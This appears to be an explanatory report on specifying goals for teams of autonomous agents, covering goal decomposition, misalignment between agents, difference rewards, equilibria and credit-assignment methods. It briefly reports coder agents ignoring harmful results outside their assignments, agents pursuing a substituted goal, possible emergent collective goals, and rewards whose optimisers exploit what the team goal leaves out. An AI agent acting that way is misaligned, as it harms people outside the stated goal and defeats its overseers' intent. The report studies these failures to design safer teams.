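# Goals in Teams of Autonomous Agents: How They Interact and How to Specify Them Safely

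## What is a goal in a team of autonomous agents?

A team of autonomous agents is a group of robots or computer programs that work towards one result while each member chooses its own actions. Examples include drones that map farmland together, and copies of a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) when one copy plans a piece of software and the others write its parts. People set a goal for the group, and then either they or one of the agents works out what each member should do towards it. Much of what goes wrong in such teams comes from a mismatch between the group's goal and what the individual members are working towards.

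*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) adopts the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it to achieve its goals. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* (Assaad, 2025), an article in the Australian Army Journal, requires that an agent can act independently, that it can react to its environment, and that its actions serve an identified goal. A sprinkler on a timer is not an agent by this definition because it does not react to its environment and runs even in the rain. For agents built on language models, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, requires a loop in which the system plans a step, carries it out with its tools, observes the result and plans again. A model that answers one question and stops is not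 an agent under this definition.

The team goal is what the people in charge want the whole group to achieve, and a local goal is what one agent receives as its own. Both fit the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), where a goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states, any of which would do. A local goal can look unlike the team goal and still serve it. For example, a delivery company wants cheap and punctual deliveries, while its driver wants to finish one route on schedule. The driver may also want to learn the guitar, which in the paper's terms is irrelevant to the company's goal, provided the driver practises after work.

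### Three forms of a goal

The first form is a number to maximise. Suppose four drones have to photograph a field of 100 hectares, and write A₁ for the ground that drone 1 photographs, A₂ for drone 2, and so on. The team goal is then

G = area of (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ A₄),

where the sign ∪ joins the four pieces of ground and counts any overlap once. A designer might also give each drone a number of its own, say the area that it photographs itself. In reinforcement learning, where an agent finds out by trial and error which actions score well, such a number is the agent's reward. The two numbers can come apart. If drones 1 and 2 both photograph the same ten hectares, each earns ten, but G goes up by ten and not by twenty. (Local rewards that rise exactly when an agent's action raises G are factored; these are not.)

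A goal can also be a logical condition, which either holds or does not. Chin and colleagues give the example of an office thermostat that should keep the temperature T within two degrees of 20 °C, so the condition is 18 ≤ T ≤ 22. Under this condition, 17.9 °C is as much a failure as 5 °C, and 20 °C is no better than 21.5 °C. Such conditions are useful for limits that nobody wants to trade for other gains, such as a rule that no two drones ever come within ten metres of each other. If the designer instead adds that rule to G as a penalty, enough extra hectares can outweigh the penalty for a near miss.

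A goal can also be a written instruction, which is the usual form for agents that run on language models. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to book flights to a conference. The first time, the agent books a flight that arrives just before the first session and another that leaves just after the last. The next time, it books the return for the morning of the final day because that flight is on sale. Both bookings fit the instruction, because the user did not write down what they wanted for the last day.

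A condition directly specifies the set of desired states. A number ranks states without setting a threshold for which are acceptable, and an instruction specifies a set only after someone interprets it. For older kinds of agent, an engineer did the interpreting. Assaad describes how human decision-makers set an overall, largely qualitative goal, which designers then translate into functions for the machine to optimise, and concludes that a machine's goals are necessarily quantitative. That is a fair account of most robots and learning agents, but it is too strong for language-model agents, which can take an instruction in prose and interpret it themselves.

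In the older belief–desire–intention model, which Dignum and Dignum describe, an agent stores its beliefs, its desires, and the desires it has committed to separately. Because the goal is explicit, the agent can check its plans against it and can tell when to give up. For example, a booking agent of this type tries every sensible route from Amsterdam to Paris and then stops, without offering a flight via Rome. A language-model agent typically has no such store, so observers have to infer its goal from its behaviour.

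### One agent or many?

Four drones are mapping a field, each assigned its own 25-hectare strip, and one crashes. If the other three carry on as before, each meets its local goal in full, but a quarter of the field goes unmapped. If they instead divide the missing strip among themselves, each covers a little over 33 hectares and the map is complete. Assaad uses a similar drone survey to ask whether a swarm (a group of similar robots that coordinate among themselves) is many agents or one. Walker and colleagues propose guiding a swarm through selected leaders, which presupposes that its members act as individuals, while Giles and Giammarco treat the swarm as a single agent with a single goal. Assaad argues that the answer depends on the case. Drones that keep to their own strips are individual agents, but drones that divide up the missing strip are better described as one collective agent.

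The answer matters because it decides which goals somebody has to write. For a swarm of individuals, Assaad would have the planners define and monitor a local goal for every drone; for a collective agent they define one global goal and monitor that. (Four rules for wording the goals apply in both cases.)

This is somewhat circular, because Assaad classifies the swarm by the level of its goals and then uses the classification to choose that level. We can avoid the circularity by classifying the swarm by what the surviving drones do after one crashes, which anyone can observe. Even then, "one global goal" describes the commander's view better than the engineer's. Each drone in the self-healing swarm still needs spare battery and its own rules for noticing the loss and agreeing who flies where. The local goals are harder to write because they now depend on what happens to the other drones.

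Teams of language-model agents start out more like the drones with separate strips. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that each agent works from its own local context and has no automatic access to the team's overall state. If one agent drops its part of the work, the others learn of it only through a message or a shared file.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which groups of agents played a guessing game without talking to one another and with very little feedback on the group's result. It measured how far each group's behaviour had a structure beyond that of its members. Groups with no special prompt showed joint patterns over time but little coordinated alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them, and adding an instruction to think about what the others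 might do made their contributions complementary. These results come from one simple game, but they suggest that a group can act like a single agent to a greater or lesser degree, and that a prompt can change that degree.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member. Reid and colleagues call this emergent collective agency and think it is most pressing in open environments, where no central authority governs the agents. They cite observations of milder effects, in which populations of language-model agents settled on common conventions and developed collective biases. A goal that arose this way would be missing from any list of goals that people had written.

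### From what people want to what agents do

Between a wish and the behaviour of a team lie several versions of the goal. For the drones they might run as follows.

1. What people want: a map on which a farmer can find diseased crops.
2. The team goal as stated: photograph all 100 hectares before noon.
3. The local goals: drone 1 photographs strip 1, drone 2 strip 2, and so on.
4. What each agent in fact pursues: whatever its software or training makes it do, perhaps to cover ground as fast as it can.

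Two faults are likely between the wish and the stated goal. In what Chin and colleagues call an articulation failure, people never put part of what they want into words. In a misaligned proxy, also their term, people state something measurable that only roughly tracks what they want. The drones could photograph every hectare through morning mist and still meet the stated goal perfectly. At the bank Wells Fargo, which was accused of pushing its staff too hard to increase the number of accounts per customer, staff opened numerous fake accounts. Faults at this link are hard to detect because any check that uses the stated goal as its standard will pass.

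The fault between the team goal and the local goals is a bad decomposition, in which the local goals do not add up to the team goal. For example, the strips might leave a lane between them that is not assigned to any agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in software. A project-manager agent split a programming task into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coder agents. The task included a safety goal that depended on how the finished system behaved, so no single module could secure it. The coders tended to stay within their assignments even when they saw harmful results that they would have dealt with if they were working alone. People often want an agent to keep to its assignment, as the paper acknowledges, so it would be odd to put all the blame on the coders.

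The last link runs from the local goal to the agent's conduct, where an agent can end up pursuing the wrong goal. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that has to make an appointment with a particular person. When that person is unavailable, the agent makes an appointment with somebody else, whereas a human assistant would have tried another day. The agent has pursued "get an appointment" instead of "get an appointment with that person". In a team, the mistake can spread because other agents may act on the result before any person notices.

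Any of these links can hold at first and break later. Chin and colleagues use the term "goal drift" for goals that agree at first but change gradually until they no longer agree. A link can also break when the goals stay the same but circumstances change. For example, a driver's order to deliver a load by road may serve the company in the morning but stop serving it by noon because bad weather has closed the road.

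### Vertical and horizontal misalignment

Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one contributes to the other, and misaligned if pursuing one jeopardises the other. Misalignment is vertical when a local goal departs from the goal above it. The driver who sets out to steal the parcels is an extreme case. Misalignment is horizontal when two goals at the same level conflict. Their example is a company where one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output. Both managers serve real goals of the company, but together they achieve little except staff turnover.

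The example of the two managers shows why local goals need to be compared with each other as well as with the team goal. Lower costs and higher output are both good for the company, so a reviewer who looked at either assignment alone would approve it. But dismissing staff saves money only if nobody hires replacements the next week. Whether one manager's actions contribute to the company's goal depends on what the other is doing, so a horizontal conflict can make both assignments bad even if each is sound on its own.

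Some of these conflicts happen because agents don't know what the others have done. For example, a chef might salt food that an assistant has already salted. The assistant could have prevented this by telling the chef. But telling the two managers about each other would not resolve their conflict, because someone above them has to decide how much output the company should give up for how much saving.

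### One principal or several

Chin and colleagues also mention two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until one book was priced at more than 23 million dollars. This too is horizontal misalignment, but the sellers were separate businesses, so each system served a different principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts).

Carichon and colleagues distinguish three kinds of setting. In collaborative settings, all agents share one objective. In mixed-motive settings, agents cooperate but have individual goals that may diverge. In competitive settings, one side gains only if another fails. In their example of mixed motives, agents for an aid organisation, two governments and a logistics company all have to get medical supplies to earthquake victims. The aid organisation wants to distribute supplies according to need, each government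 favours its own citizens, and the company is concerned with its costs and contracts. Rewording the common goal would not remove these differences, because they are differences between the principals.

Reid and colleagues sort systems by who governs them. Under singular governance, one organisation has authority over every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. Open environments have no central authority. The two classifications overlap but don't match exactly. The managers, for example, had the same employer but still worked against each other. Under singular governance, someone can rewrite both assignments, whereas the aid organisation and the governments can only negotiate.

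This report mainly covers teams that share a goal set by one authority. It also covers groups whose members answer to different principals when their conflicts help explain what happens inside single-authority teams.

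## When does an agent that serves its own goal also serve the team's?

After expressing the team goal as a number G, people must choose a reward for each agent. Ideally, any agent that raises its own reward also raises G, so nobody has to supervise the agents individually. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) sets out a theory of how to choose such rewards. Wolpert and Tumer had in mind groups of satellites, planetary rovers and network routers, which have little central control and are hard to model fully. The agents in these groups are reinforcement learners, so the designer influences them mainly through what their rewards measure.

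### Factored and learnable rewards

Write z for the choices of all the agents together, and gᵢ for the reward of agent i. The reward is factored if

sign [gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] = sign [G(z) − G(z′)]

for any two sets of choices z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does. In words, if the others stay as they are, agent i's reward goes up exactly when G goes up. Only the signs have to match. A designer can double the reward, or add a bonus that depends only on what the other agents do, and it stays factored.

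The condition covers one agent changing at a time, and it allows an agent to lower the rewards of others as long as G rises. It differs from the requirement that the rewards add up to G, which may seem more natural. Wolpert and Tumer use rush-hour traffic to show why adding up is not enough. Suppose each driver is rewarded for a quick journey, and G is the sum of these rewards. A change that speeds up everybody's journey raises G, but no driver can make such a change alone. Each driver picks the road that is quickest for them, and the result is a jam.

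Learnability measures how easily an agent can see the effect of its own actions in its reward:

learnability = (average change in gᵢ when agent i acts differently) ÷ (average change in gᵢ when the others act differently).

The top line is the signal the agent is trying to detect, and the bottom line is the noise. Suppose a designer gives every agent G as its reward, which Wolpert and Tumer call a team game. This reward is factored by definition, since an agent that raises G raises its own reward. But in a team of several hundred, G changes mostly because of what the other agents do, so an agent can hardly tell whether its last action helped.

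A reward with no noise would depend only on the agent's own action, but such a reward usually can't be factored. Suppose one agent picks a number x, another picks y, and G is the product xy. If the first agent's reward is x, it learns quickly to pick large numbers, which raises G when y is positive but lowers it when y is negative. A factored reward would have to depend on y, so it would no longer be free of noise. Wolpert and Tumer advise accepting a compromise and giving factoredness more weight as the agents approach a stable pattern of behaviour, because otherwise they may settle on the wrong one.

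### The difference reward

The difference reward is a compromise that keeps factoredness in full. It pays each agent the G that the team achieved, minus the G that the team would have had without that agent:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z without agent i).

Dᵢ is factored. The subtracted term leaves out agent i, so it does not depend on what agent i does. When agent i alone changes its action, Dᵢ therefore changes by exactly as much as G.

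Suppose two drones have to photograph sites A, B and C, which are worth 10, 9 and 1. A site counts once, however many drones photograph it. Drone 1 can reach A or B, and drone 2 can reach A or C. The table compares the difference reward with a selfish reward, which gives each drone the full value of the site it photographs.

| Drone 1, drone 2 | G | Selfish rewards | Difference reward of drone 1 | Difference reward of drone 2 |
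|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| A, C | 11 | 10 and 1 | 11 − 1 = 10 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| B, A | 19 | 9 and 10 | 19 − 10 = 9 | 19 − 9 = 10 |
| B, C | 10 | 9 and 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 |

Under the selfish reward, each drone gets a higher reward at A than at its other site, whatever the other drone does, so both go to A and G is 10. The reward is perfectly learnable but not factored, since drone 1 loses one point by moving from A to B while G gains nine. Under the difference reward, a drone that duplicates the other's work gets nothing, so drone 1 gains nine points by the same move.

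The subtracted term doesn't have to describe a world without the agent. Any term that ignores the agent's own action leaves the reward factored, and two versions have become standard. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, give both. The Wonderful Life utility replaces the agent's action with a fixed one, cᵢ, which may mean doing nothing:

WLUᵢ = G(z) − G(z with cᵢ in place of agent i's action).

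It takes its name from the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived. The Aristocrat utility subtracts an average over all the actions that the agent could have taken:

AUᵢ = G(z) − average of G over agent i's possible actions, with the others unchanged.

With drone 2 at A, G is 10 if drone 1 goes to A and 19 if it goes to B, an average of 14.5. Drone 1's Aristocrat utility is therefore −4.5 for going to A and 4.5 for going to B. Of all the difference rewards, this one comes closest to the highest possible learnability, under approximations that Tumer and Wolpert describe as benign. It takes more work to compute, because it requires evaluating G for each action the agent might have taken, or estimating the average.

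A difference reward is usually less noisy than G because much of the other agents' effect appears in both of its terms and cancels. This works best when each agent is a small part of the team, and it can fail in a team of two. Suppose the drones are at A and C. If drone 2 moves to A, G falls by only 1, but drone 1's difference reward falls by 10. If drone 1 moves to B instead, both fall by 1. Drone 1 could therefore learn more easily from G in that starting position.

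### Two stable plans

The best plan in the table, with drone 1 at B and drone 2 at A, is a Nash equilibrium under difference rewards, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If drone 1 left for A, its reward would fall from 9 to 0, and if drone 2 left for C, its reward would fall from 10 to 1. But the plan with drone 1 at A and drone 2 at C is also an equilibrium. Drone 1's reward would fall from 10 to 9 if it left, and drone 2's would fall from 1 to 0, so the drones can get stuck at a G of 11 when 19 is possible. Both drones have to move to reach the better plan, and whichever moves first lowers its own reward.

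The plan they reach depends on the order in which they move. Suppose both start on the ground and choose in turn. If drone 1 chooses first, it takes A for 10 points. Drone 2 would then add nothing at A but 1 point at C, so it takes C and G ends at 11. If drone 2 chooses first, it takes A, drone 1 takes B for 9 points, and G ends at 19. If both start at A instead, the order has the opposite effect, and G ends at 19 when drone 1 moves first and at 11 when drone 2 does.

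If the drones change their plans one at a time, they are at least guaranteed to settle on one. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied such games in the 1990s and called them potential games. In an exact potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its action, a single number called the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's reward. With difference rewards, the potential is G. Each time an agent improves its own reward, G rises, and because the number of plans is finite, the improvements must eventually stop. The drones are then at an equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its action alone, but a different plan might still give a higher G.

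If the drones move at the same moment, even this guarantee fails. If both start at A, each sees that it earns nothing there, so drone 1 flies to B and drone 2 to C. Each then sees 10 points available at A, and both fly back. They can repeat this forever while G stays at 10.

Drone 1 still chooses the bad plan even if it chooses first and correctly foresees how drone 2 will respond. If drone 1 takes A, drone 2 goes to C and drone 1 earns 10. If drone 1 takes B, drone 2 goes to A and drone 1 earns only 9, so it takes A. With G as its reward, it would have compared 11 with 19 and taken B. The two-line proof doesn't apply here because drone 2's choice, and therefore the subtracted term, now depends on drone 1's choice.

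Wolpert and Tumer's theory covers this case. They define an agent's effect set as everything that changes because of what the agent does, and they prove that a difference reward is factored if it removes the whole effect set. Drone 2's choice belongs to drone 1's effect set, so the designer has to remove both drones from the subtracted term. This leaves zero, and the right reward for drone 1 is therefore G. In large systems nobody knows the effect sets exactly. In a simulation of network traffic, Wolpert and Tumer guessed that a router mainly affects its own future, and their routers achieved better overall throughput than routers that always knew and took the shortest path.

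### How bad can an equilibrium be?

The worse equilibrium in the example achieves 11 of a possible 19, or 58%. It could not have fallen below half, because of a theorem that Adrian Vetta published in 2002. As *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) restates the theorem, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible G if G never falls as the agents contribute more and is submodular. Submodular means that G has diminishing returns, so an agent adds no more to a large group than it would have added to a smaller part of it. Photographing sites has this property, because a drone is more likely to duplicate another drone's work when more drones are already out.

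The theorem also requires that each agent earn at least what it adds to G and that the rewards together not exceed G (*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, 2024). The difference reward meets both conditions when returns diminish (*Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, 2022).

The argument is short enough to follow on the two drones at A and C.

1. Ask what each would earn by switching alone to its part in the best plan. Drone 1 would earn 9 at B and drone 2 would earn 0 at A, a total of 9.
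2. Since the plan is an equilibrium, the drones earn at least that much where they are. They earn 10 and 1, a total of 11.
3. Since returns diminish, the total in step 1 is at least what the team would gain by adding the whole best plan to the present one. All three sites together are worth 20, so that gain is 20 − 11 = 9. It can't be smaller than the gap between the best plan and the present one, which is 19 − 11 = 8.
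4. The rewards in step 2 add up to no more than the present G.

The present G is therefore at least as large as the gap between it and the best G, so it is at least half the best G.

The limit of one half is exact, because if B were worth 10 and C nothing, the bad equilibrium would give 10 and the best plan 20. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) has an example of the same form, with two sites worth 1 each and one agent that either visits the contested site or stays at home. The paper also shows that the worst case remains one half when agents' rewards mix their own payoff with a share of G.

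The selfish reward has no such guarantee, because the two drones' rewards add up to 20 when both photograph a site worth 10. Suppose ten drones can all reach site A, worth 10, and each also has a site of its own worth 9. Selfish drones all go to A, so G is 10 out of a possible 91. Under difference rewards, exactly one drone goes to A in any equilibrium, and G is 91.

The guarantee also disappears when agents achieve more together than they would separately. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) notes that without diminishing returns, the worst equilibrium may not achieve any fixed fraction of the best G, even if each agent's reward equals its contribution. Suppose two robots can each sweep a floor, which is worth 1 per robot, or push a crate, which is worth 100 but needs both of them. If both are sweeping, a robot that switches to the crate alone loses its point and moves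 nothing, so both keep sweeping and G stays at 2 when it could be 100. A lot of teamwork requires agents to act together like this, so the one-half bound is less reassuring for teams whose members depend on each other than for teams that divide an area among their members.

Where returns do diminish, a designer may be able to do better than one half by giving up factoredness. For example, drones at the same site could split its value equally. If drone 1 is at A and drone 2 is at C, drone 2 gains by joining drone 1, since half of A is worth 5 and C is worth 1. G falls from 11 to 10. Drone 1 then gains by leaving its 5 points at A for 9 at B, and G rises to 19. Here the equal split has only one equilibrium, which is the best plan. This is still a potential game, but its potential differs from G and goes from 11 to 15 to 19 over these two steps.

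The equal split doesn't always produce a higher G than difference rewards. If B were worth 4, both drones would stay at A under the equal split, with 5 points each, and G would be 10. Difference rewards would lead to a G of 11 or 14.

Jason Marden, Adam Wierman and others have developed the study of this choice into a field called utility design, which looks for the reward rule with the best worst-case guarantee. For problems where each site counts once, *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) reports that Martin Gairing found the best achievable guarantee, 1 − 1/e or about 63% of the optimum, and a rule that attains it. For a wider class of problems, the paper's own rule guarantees 1 − c/e of the optimum, where c lies between 0 and 1 and measures how sharply returns diminish. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018)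 derives exact guarantees and applies them to assigning vehicles to targets. For problems where agents are worth more together, *Distributed control and game design* (2019) finds that even the best rule of this type has a very poor guarantee.

These figures are worst-case outcomes at equilibrium. They don't cover whether learning agents reach an equilibrium or how long that takes.

### The bar problem

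Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested this in simulation on a version of Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. The bar is dull when empty and unpleasant when packed, so a night with y visitors contributes y·e^(−y/6) to G, which peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors. Six visitors on every night would account for only 42 agents, but all 168 have to go on some night. The best plan is therefore to send six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which then contributes almost nothing.

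Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night and updated the estimate for the night it had just attended. It usually chose nights with high estimates but sometimes tried others, and it experimented less over time. The learning method and its settings were the same in every run, and only the reward changed. In one condition each agent received an equal share of the night's value, in another the whole week's G, and in a third the Wonderful Life utility with "stayed at home" as the fixed action. The results are averages over 50 runs.

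Agents with the Wonderful Life utility found the best plan. In week 2,000, a typical week late in the run, they were spread exactly as described above, with a G of 13.05. Agents that received G had a G of 6.01 that week. They also reached the optimum eventually, but took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as the agents with the Wonderful Life utility. Agents with equal shares did badly and got worse over time, ending up spread evenly over the week, 24 to a night, with a G of 3.25.

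Equal shares fail because they give agents a reason to leave the best plan. Under that plan, each of the 132 agents on the packed night gets a share of practically zero. An agent that moves to a good night becomes its seventh visitor and gets e^(−7/6), or about 0.31. Agents therefore keep moving until every night is overcrowded and everyone gets about 0.02. Under the Wonderful Life utility, the same move would earn the agent −0.03, because a seventh visitor slightly lowers the good night's value. The agent does better to stay where it is, at about zero.

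Equal shares worked well for the two drones because a second drone at a site is redundant but harmless. But an extra visitor to a full bar makes the evening worse for everyone there. Because of this harm, the one-half bound does not cover the bar problem, and the evidence that the difference reward works there is experimental.

The team reward was slow because each agent's effect on G was hard to detect among the effects of 167 others. Wolpert and colleagues put the learnability of the Wonderful Life utility at about 11 times that of G, but their published formula gives about 23 for these settings, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. In a second version of the problem, where only one night counted towards G, the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the Wonderful Life utility. The team reward worked well in small groups and worse as the group grew, while group size made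 little difference to the Wonderful Life utility. An agent can also compute its Wonderful Life utility from the attendance on its own night, whereas G requires the attendance on all seven.

Later experiments mostly agree. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents pack one item each into as few bins as possible. Agents with the Wonderful Life utility used 3.3 bins on average and agents with the team reward used 7.8, while a standard search method used 6.0. In another test, agents chose formats for their music collections. The Wonderful Life utility worked far better when its fixed action was "chooses every format" than when it was "chooses no format", although both versions are factored. So it is not enough for a designer to check that a reward is factored.

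In Tumer and Wolpert's own test, agents had to pick a subset of faulty sensors whose errors cancelled out. With 100 sensors, the Aristocrat utility did best, and agents with the team reward had trouble learning. With 1,000 sensors, the Aristocrat utility beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty. Unlike the other methods, including the Wonderful Life utility, it made good use of the extra sensors. All these tests come from the same small group of researchers and use simple agents that each make one choice at a time.

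### Why companies can't pay people this way

Equal shares in the bar problem always add up to the value of the night. Partners in a firm would expect the same, since their pay has to come from what the firm earns. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that this requirement makes it impossible to give everyone the right incentive.

Border's notes *Moral hazard in teams* describe a team in which each member i chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that member vᵢ(aᵢ). Together the members produce an output x. Nobody can observe the individual efforts, so pay can depend only on x. A sharing rule gives member i the amount sᵢ(x), and the shares must add up to x.

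For the team as a whole, member i should work until a little more effort costs as much as it produces, so that vᵢ′ = ∂x/∂aᵢ. But each member weighs effort against its own pay, so it stops when vᵢ′ = sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ. The two conditions match only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that member i receives all of each extra dollar of output. The same must hold for every other member, so in a team of five, total pay would have to rise by five dollars for each extra dollar of output, but it can rise by only one.

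Two partners can each do an hour's work that earns their firm 10 and takes effort equivalent to losing 6. The hour is worth doing, but if they split the income equally, each gets only 5 for their own hour, so neither works.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in a principal who runs a scheme in which the partners' payments need not add up to what the firm earns. For example, the partners could get 10 each if the firm earns the full 20 and nothing if it earns less. Each then has a reason to work if the other does, since 10 − 6 is more than 0. But if neither expects the other to work, both stay idle, so the scheme also has a bad equilibrium. The principal has to keep the money when the target is missed, because the threat would not be credible if the partners could share it. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that such schemes do not work in general for people who dislike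 risk.

None of this limits the reward of a learning agent, which is a number in a computer's memory that nobody has to fund. When all 168 agents in the bar problem received the whole of G, their rewards added up to 168 times what the group had produced. Designers can often also record what each agent did and recompute G without that agent, which Holmstrom's principal cannot do. Where they can't, they need a learning method that estimates each agent's contribution. Wolpert and Tumer also note that a designer decides the whole "psychology" of an artificial agent. An employer has to work around people's existing dislike of effort, but a drone's battery use counts against it only if somebody has written that into its reward.

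The theorem applies again when the reward is scarce. If agents from several companies do a job together for a fixed fee, the companies have to divide the fee, and each agent will act according to its company's share. The same could happen inside one organisation if agents earned computing time from a limited shared pool.

### When G is wrong

Wolpert and Tumer show that with a factored reward, the better an agent is at raising its own reward, the better the result for G, given what the other agents do. They meant this as an advantage, since a designer can improve the team by installing better learners. But a factored reward ties each agent to G as written, so if G leaves something out, better learners also get better at exploiting the omission.

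Suppose that the flight to site B passes low over a hospital and does harm worth 12, which G does not include. The plan with drone 1 at B and drone 2 at A still scores 19, but its real value is 7. Selfish drones both go to A, where the real value is 10. Difference rewards make the higher-scoring plan an equilibrium, and if drone 2 chooses first, the drones adopt it immediately. Here difference rewards lead to a worse outcome than selfish rewards, because they remove the duplication that happened to keep drone 1 away from the hospital.

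Once the designer knows about the hospital, they can easily correct G by subtracting 12 whenever a drone visits B, without changing the reward rule. While drone 2 is at A, drone 1 would then earn 7 − 10 = −3 by going to B and 0 by going to A, so it stays away from B. The only remaining equilibrium has drone 1 at A and drone 2 at C, which is now also the best plan. But the rewards could not have revealed the mistake, because the designer had computed them from the faulty G.

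## How can training tell each agent what it contributed?

A designer can easily compute difference rewards for drones that photograph sites. But in a football match, nobody knows what the score would have been without one of the players, unless a simulator can rerun the match without that player. Where designers can't recompute G, the training method has to estimate each agent's contribution from experience, a problem called credit assignment.

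Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use football to show what happens when training doesn't tell each agent what it contributed. Two players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The weaker player's shots usually lead to a worse result than leaving the ball alone, so that player learns not to shoot. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem, and they found it when they trained a single controller to choose both agents' actions. When two agents instead learn separately from the team reward, each is rewarded for things its teammate did out of its sight, and the teammate's behaviour keeps changing as it learns.

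The methods below combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning program can use what every agent sees and does. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

### Splitting the team's value

Q(s, u) is the total future reward the team can expect if the agents take the joint action u in situation s. In a one-step task, this is G. A joint action contains one action for each agent, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions to compare. Value decomposition avoids this comparison by giving each agent a score Qᵢ for each of its own actions, with the aim that the agents' highest-scoring actions together form the best joint action.

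Sunehag and colleagues' method, VDN, assumes that the team's value is a sum:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, u₁) + Q₂(h₂, u₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, uₙ),

where hᵢ is everything that agent i has observed and done so far. Training repeats three steps.

1. The agents act and the team receives a reward.
2. The program adds up the agents' scores for the actions they took. It compares the sum with the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next.
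3. It adjusts all the scores to reduce the gap.

No agent ever receives a reward of its own. Its score settles at whatever value makes the sum fit best.

A sum fits the team's payoff exactly only if each action adds the same amount whatever the other agents do. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small game where this fails. Two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both do. Switching to B therefore adds 1 or 7, depending on the partner. The best-fitting sum values the three outcomes at −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5. The agents still choose B, but the sum predicts 6.5 when they will earn 8. An agent that could first choose between this game and a guaranteed 7 would wrongly take the 7. Rashid and colleagues also trained agents on a two-step game in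 which agent 1 first picks which of two payoff tables to play, and VDN failed to learn the best plan.

Their own method, QMIX, learned it. QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent.

The condition is that Q_tot never falls when an agent's own score rises, which is enough to ensure that the agents' separate choices form the best joint action. The function f is a neural network without negative weights, and a second network sets its weights according to the situation. In the small game, each agent can score A as 0 and B as 1, and f can turn the totals 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. Rashid and colleagues also tested QMIX on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. It beat VDN and several other methods, with the largest gains in harder battles and those with several types of unit.

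QMIX still assumes that an agent can rank its actions without knowing what the others are doing at that moment.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, leave the team's value in one piece. In their method, COMA, a network called the critic learns to estimate Q(s, u) during training. Agent i's credit for its action is

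Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′) · Q(s, u with u′ in place of agent i's action),

where the sum runs over all the actions u′ open to agent i, and πᵢ(u′) is the probability that it currently chooses u′. In words, the credit is how much better the action was than the agent's average action, given what the others did. Training then makes actions with positive credit more likely.

This has the same form as the Aristocrat utility, with each alternative weighted by how often the agent chooses it. COMA gets the values from the critic without rerunning the task. The critic receives the other agents' actions and produces one value for each action of agent i, so with five agents and ten actions each, it produces 10 values instead of 100,000.

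COMA makes no assumption about how the agents' contributions combine, but it depends on an accurate critic. Rashid and colleagues consider such a critic impractical to train for more than a handful of agents. COMA's convergence proof also guarantees only a local optimum, a plan that small changes in behaviour can't improve but that may be far from the best one.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is another measure of contribution. It is the average rise in G when agent i joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. If two drones both photograph a site worth 10, whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 5. Shapley credits always add up to what the team achieved, so they suit companies that have to divide a fee. But when each site counts only once, they split its value equally among the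 drones that photographed it, and an equal split is not factored.

Calculating them exactly also requires the value of G for every possible subset of the team, which means 1,024 subsets for ten agents and more than a billion for thirty. Designers therefore usually estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

### When averages mislead

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, devised a game that defeats both VDN and QMIX. Two agents choose at the same time, and the team earns:

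| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
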